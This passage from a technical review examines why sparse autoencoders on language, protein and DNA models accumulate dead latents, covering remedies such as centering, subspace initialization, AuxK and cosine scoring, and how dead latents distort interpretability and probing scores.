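For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment, OpenAI's researchers looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. This test seems close to a measure of concept coverage, but dead latents could distort it because the predictor uses pre-activations, which dead latents also have. A latent that never fires could therefore get the best score on a task, even though it contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

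OpenAI also replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero and 100% means leaving them intact, the SAE scored 98.2%. This score makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because setting the activations to zero does so much damage. The loss with the reconstruction matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Neither figure measures how much of the remaining error comes from dead latents.

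Explanation scores can also be high for explanations that are too broad, a problem that grows as latents become rarer. Recall is the share of a latent's firings that an explanation predicts, and precision is the share of predicted firings that really occur. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" predicts every firing, but its precision is low because the latent doesn't fire on most uses of the word. A method that mostly rewards recall still gives it a high score.

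Tests on random tokens can miss bad explanations of rare latents. Suppose an explanation predicts every real firing of a latent but also makes 100 false predictions for each real one, so its precision is about 1%. If the latent fires once in 1,000 tokens, a test on 1,000 random tokens will contain about 100 false predictions, which make the mistake obvious. If it fires once in a million, the same test will contain about 0.1 false predictions on average, so the explanation will usually look perfect. Large dictionaries have more of these rare latents, so their scores can rise while their explanations get worse.

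To measure precision with little compute, the OpenAI team used an automatic method that describes a latent by short patterns of tokens. The method can test a pattern on a lot of text, but it captures only simple patterns. It uses up to 16 examples of the latent firing to build the description and 16 more to test recall, so like other automated scores, it has trouble with dead and ultra-rare latents.

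The same bias may affect newer results. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that latents that fire less often tend to get higher interpretability scores. In their test, a language model uses an explanation of a latent to pick out the passages where it fires. If the other passages are mostly unrelated text, an explanation that is far too broad can still succeed. Rare latents may be easier to explain, but this test would give them higher scores even if they were not.

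### Dead shares in recent open releases

*Gemma Scope 2* is one of the largest open collections of SAEs. It covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of up to about a million latents. McDougall and colleagues initialize the encoder with the decoder's directions, as OpenAI did. They plot the latents' firing rates over about 51 million tokens but do not report what share of latents are dead.

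*REINS SAE*, a 2026 release for the Qwen3.5 language models, reports that on average 0.60% of latents are dead for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.33% for the 2-billion-parameter one. These SAEs use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token, here 128, but lets the number vary from token to token. Low dead shares are less surprising with 128 active latents than they would be at k = 32.

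If a release for an open model does not report its share of dead latents, users can run the model on a large sample of text and count them. Outsiders cannot do this for the Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries because Anthropic and OpenAI have not released those models' weights.

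## Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Three studies of open models vary fewer factors at a time than the comparison between Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. They suggest that the activations matter at least as much as dictionary size. In one of them, a dictionary with almost no dead latents did badly on a test of concepts.

### The same dictionary in two parts of one model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained some TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and others on its attention outputs, the vectors that attention layers add to that stream. The SAEs differed only in dictionary size, L0 and place in the model. All used the same training text, 800 million training tokens and the same 10-million-token test for dead latents. The results below are for an L0 of 32.

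| Activations | Effective rank | Dead at n = 16,384 | Dead at n = 65,536 | Growth in alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 1.6% | 17.1% | 3.4 times |
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 84.8% | 94.0% | 1.6 times |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 27.0% | 61.3% | 2.1 times |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 68.7% | 87.2% | 1.6 times |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 4.0 times |
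| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 58.5% | 78.8% | 2.0 times |

Larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead latents in every case, but how much the extra size increased the number of alive latents depended heavily on the activations. On layer 7's attention outputs, quadrupling the dictionary raised the number of alive latents from about 2,490 to 3,920, a gain equal to only 3% of the 49,152 latents added. On the residual stream at the same layer, the gain was 78% of the number added.

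These figures also depend on L0. At an L0 of 128, fewer than 0.5% of the residual-stream latents were dead at any size or layer, but 37% to 65% of the latents in the attention dictionaries of 65,536 were still dead. Training dictionaries of every size on the same number of tokens may exaggerate the effect of size. Gao and colleagues estimated that, for GPT-4, a dictionary four times as large needs about 2.5 times as many tokens to converge.

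### Effective rank

Wang and colleagues link the difference to the number of dimensions that the activations really use. Each activation vector has 4,096 entries, but the vectors may vary much more in some directions than in others. To measure this, the researchers subtract the mean from 10 million vectors and compute singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the spread of the vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. They then turn the singular values into shares of the total and take the exponential of the entropy:

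pₖ = σₖ / Σ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

If the spread is equal in r directions and zero in the rest, the effective rank is r. If only two directions have any spread, in the ratio 3 to 1, the effective rank is about 1.75. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream.

The proposed explanation is that an SAE normally starts with random directions, many of which fit the active part of the space poorly, so their latents have small pre-activations that seldom rank among the k largest. The researchers also examined Llama Scope, an open collection of SAEs for the same model, and again found more dead latents where the effective rank was lower. They describe this as a strong correlation and do not settle the mechanism, although they call low dimensionality a "root cause" in a figure caption.

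In the paper's own table, 61.3% of latents were dead at layer 15 and 1.4% at layer 23. Effective rank can't explain that gap, because the residual stream has almost the same effective rank at both layers.

An experiment supports the explanation better than the correlation does. Wang and colleagues use a method they call active subspace initialization, which projects the latents' random starting directions onto the directions in which the activations vary most, usually the top 768. On layer 15's attention outputs, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, this cut the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 4. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made training worse, so the choice of subspace matters. The method barely helped on the residual stream at layer 15, which suggests that the latents there died for some other reason.

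For dictionaries of 1 million latents on attention outputs, the dead share fell from 87% to under 1% through a combination of the new initialization and a switch from the Adam optimizer to SparseAdam. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and continues to apply them to a latent that has stopped firing. When the latent fires again, these stale averages can produce an oversized update that permanently stops it from firing. SparseAdam updates a latent only when it fires. The two optimizers also used different learning rates, each chosen by a separate search.

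### What revived latents add

At the largest sizes, AuxK left fewer dead latents than the new initialization alone, but its reconstructions were worse. For a given number of alive latents, the AuxK dictionaries had the highest error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revives contribute little.

The same pattern appears in a smaller comparison at layer 7, again on attention outputs with 32,768 latents:

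| Training method | Dead latents | Normalized MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 25,836 | 0.329 |
| AuxK | 98 | 0.298 |
| Active subspace initialization | 5,308 | 0.289 |

The revived latents were of some use here, since AuxK lowered the error by 9%, but the new initialization lowered it by 12% with about 5,200 fewer alive latents. At layer 15, with an L0 of 70, AuxK kept about 8,700 more latents alive than plain TopK but lowered the error by only 0.8%.

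The new initialization changes where every latent starts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the revived latents. Its dictionaries might reconstruct better because all their latents are better, and the latents AuxK revived may not be unusually poor.

Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of whether a person could interpret the extra latents. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each SAE, 31 from the SAE trained with the new initialization showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 from plain TopK. The latents that the method keeps alive seem about as interpretable as the others, though a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

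### An offset that silences latents before training

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on different models, keeping the number of latents at 8,192 and k at 64. For each model, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the run with the lowest error. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The kind of data and the selected learning rate could also differ between models.

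They traced much of the difference to the average activation. In some models, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly the same on every input. If μ is the mean activation vector and wᵢ holds the encoder weights of latent i, the latent's pre-activation at the start of training is

wᵢ·x = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The first term is a constant shift, and only the second depends on the input. When the shift is strongly negative, no input can make the latent fire. The researchers measure the strength of the effect by

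γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. If the encoder weights point in random directions, then across latents the shift follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the length of the vector. Across inputs, the variable part has a typical standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d. The largest of N random draws from a bell curve is about C standard deviations above the mean, where C is 4.26 for N = 100,000. A latent is therefore dead if its shift is more than C times ‖σ‖/√d below zero, and the expected share of such latents is

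Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, which gives Φ(−0.28), or 39%. The share cannot exceed 50%, because half of all random directions have a positive shift.

A TopK SAE also loses latents that never reach the top k, so the estimate becomes Φ(t − C/γ), where t is the value that a fraction k/n of a standard normal distribution exceeds. With n = 8,192 and k = 64, t is 2.42 and the estimate for AlphaFold3 rises to 98%, matching the share the researchers measured before training.

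In these estimates, the expected dead share before training depends on the dictionary size n for a TopK SAE but not for a ReLU SAE. At a γ of 3, quadrupling a TopK dictionary of 8,192 latents with k fixed at 64 would raise the expected share from 84% to 93%. An offset like this could have left some latents dead in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which did not center their input, but it can't by itself explain why their dead share rose with size.

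Across 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents whose pre-activations were always negative and 0.89 with the share that never ranked in the top k. Both correlations are for untrained SAEs. The formula assumes that the variable part follows a bell curve. Where large values are more common than a bell curve predicts, as in some middle layers of the protein model ESM3, the formula overestimates the share of always-negative latents by 5 to 9 percentage points.

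Training can revive latents that start out dead if the shared bias b learns the mean, but this takes longer when ‖μ‖ is larger, even at the same γ. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15 and about 98% of latents dead at the start, but ‖μ‖ was about 160 times larger in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3. Without centering, the final share of dead latents varies widely with the learning rate, which may be why this AlphaFold3 figure is higher than the 72% in the main comparison.

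AuxK does little to revive latents silenced by the offset, because it gives no gradient to a latent with a negative pre-activation. A simpler remedy is to set b to a typical activation before training, which removes the offset. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

The exception was Evo1, a model of DNA, where 73% of latents were still dead after centering. In Evo1, 4 of the 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance. When Simon and colleagues gradually equalized the variance across directions, the share of latents that were dead before training fell steadily to zero. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that concentrated variance can cause dead latents, though variance is far more concentrated in Evo1 than in Llama's attention outputs.

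An offset might also explain the exception at layer 15 of Llama. Wang and colleagues subtract the mean before computing effective rank, so effective rank does not reflect an offset, but their SAEs receive uncentered activations. Measuring γ at layers 15 and 23 would test this explanation.

### Concept coverage in ESM3

Simon and colleagues also compared centered and uncentered SAEs on the same ESM3 layer, with k lowered to 16, and counted how many of 187 biological concepts had a matching latent.

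| Dictionary size n | Concepts found, uncentered | Concepts found, centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centered dictionary of 2,048 latents found more concepts than the uncentered one of 8,192. Quadrupling the uncentered dictionary added only 12 concepts. The researchers chose the 187 concepts from a list of 833 because SAEs on a related model, ESM2, had found them at least moderately well, so the counts don't cover harder concepts.

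The number of alive latents may account for much of the difference. In the k = 64 runs, uncentered dictionaries of 8,192 latents ended with roughly 1,400 to 2,000 alive, no more than a small dictionary with nearly all its latents alive. But the alive count doesn't explain everything, because a dictionary with fewer dead latents can still be worse. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length also cut the dead share on ESM3, from about 75% to about 20%, yet the resulting SAE found fewer concepts than the uncentered one with most of its latents dead.

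### A dictionary with almost no dead latents

In Naihin and Stambler's *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), tripling the dictionary from 16,384 to 49,152 latents raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4% in runs of 50 million tokens at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. The number of alive latents grew from about 3,700 to 5,200. Tripling the average number of active latents as well, from 80 to 240, lowered the dead share to 31%. These runs apparently did not use AuxK, since a 16,384-latent run that the paper describes as lacking it ended with a similar dead share, 78.3%.

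The same paper compares two ways of deciding which latents fire. A standard SAE scores a latent by the inner product of its encoder weights w and the activation x, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x). The score therefore depends on the length of x as well as its direction. Qwen3 rescales x to a standard length before each of its layers reads it, so Naihin and Stambler argue that an SAE should mostly ignore length. Their version uses the score

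eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(w, x) + c

where training sets a, b and c separately for each latent, and x is first centered. If a is 0, length has no effect, and if a is 1, the score is an ordinary inner product with w scaled to length 1. Training settled on an average a of 0.08.

In the main comparison, both designs were trained on 500 million tokens at layer 18, with 65,536 latents, an average of 80 active per token, and AuxK. The text, optimizer and learning rate were also the same, but the standard SAE's encoder weights started a tenth as large as the other design's.

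| Measure | Standard SAE | Cosine SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dead share | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.771 |
| Latents judged interpretable | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Single-latent probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.813 |

Only the last measure, single-latent probing, separates the two designs. It reports the accuracy of the best latent on a classification task, here averaged over eight datasets. The accuracies had standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.013 across three training runs, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was largest for identifying natural and programming languages. The standard SAE did slightly better on sentiment.

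If an SAE has no dead latents, each latent fires on something, but it may not represent a useful concept. A latent revived by AuxK can reduce the reconstruction error without corresponding to any concept on a researcher's list. Naihin and Stambler argue that most latents in the standard SAE respond to the length of the activation. They found that 8,661 latents in the standard SAE had a close match in the cosine SAE. The unmatched latents in the standard SAE did 86% of their firing on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. Restricting both dictionaries to matched latents shrank the probing gap from about 15 percentage points to 2.

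That evidence does not show that every unmatched latent is a length detector. The 86% is calculated over all firings, so a minority of very active latents could account for most of it. The figure for the cosine SAE was also high, at 57%. Unmatched latents may also represent something the eight datasets do not test, which would fit with the equal interpretability scores.

Another experiment complicates the claim that the standard SAE never learned the missing concepts. The researchers computed the activations of a standard SAE, trained on 50 million tokens, with the cosine score and without retraining. Probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the same as for an SAE trained with the cosine score. Much of the useful information must already have been in the unchanged weights, but the standard score obscured it. Reconstruction became much worse, so changing the score without retraining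 does not produce a usable SAE.

### When reviving latents does not help

Naihin and Stambler also tested whether reviving dead latents would improve probing. They used AbsTopK, which keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values on each token, in runs of 50 million tokens at layer 18. With the standard score, 92.4% of latents were dead despite AuxK. Latents with large encoder weights were selected most often, so they fixed the length of every latent's encoder weight vector at 1. This revived about 60,000 latents, lowering the dead share to 0.0%. The variance explained rose from 0.636 to 0.670, but probing accuracy with the best latent for each task fell from 0.690 to 0.668.

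In the same set of runs, a standard TopK dictionary with 91.7% of its latents dead scored 0.731 on probing, while a standard BatchTopK dictionary with no dead latents scored 0.530. The size of that gap is unreliable. Nominally the same BatchTopK run scored 0.694 and 0.731 in other experiments in the paper, so the two designs may be about equal. The probing labels are also common categories, such as languages, occupations and news topics, and the roughly 5,400 latents still alive in the TopK dictionary could be enough to predict them.

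Even the figure of zero dead latents in the main comparison depends on the sample. When Naihin and Stambler matched latents across the dictionaries, they counted 64,450 of the standard SAE's 65,536 latents as alive, leaving 1.7% dead. For the interpretability test, they report only 17,300 to 18,700 alive latents in each dictionary, presumably because that test used much less text. The interpretability percentages may therefore describe only roughly the most active quarter of each dictionary.
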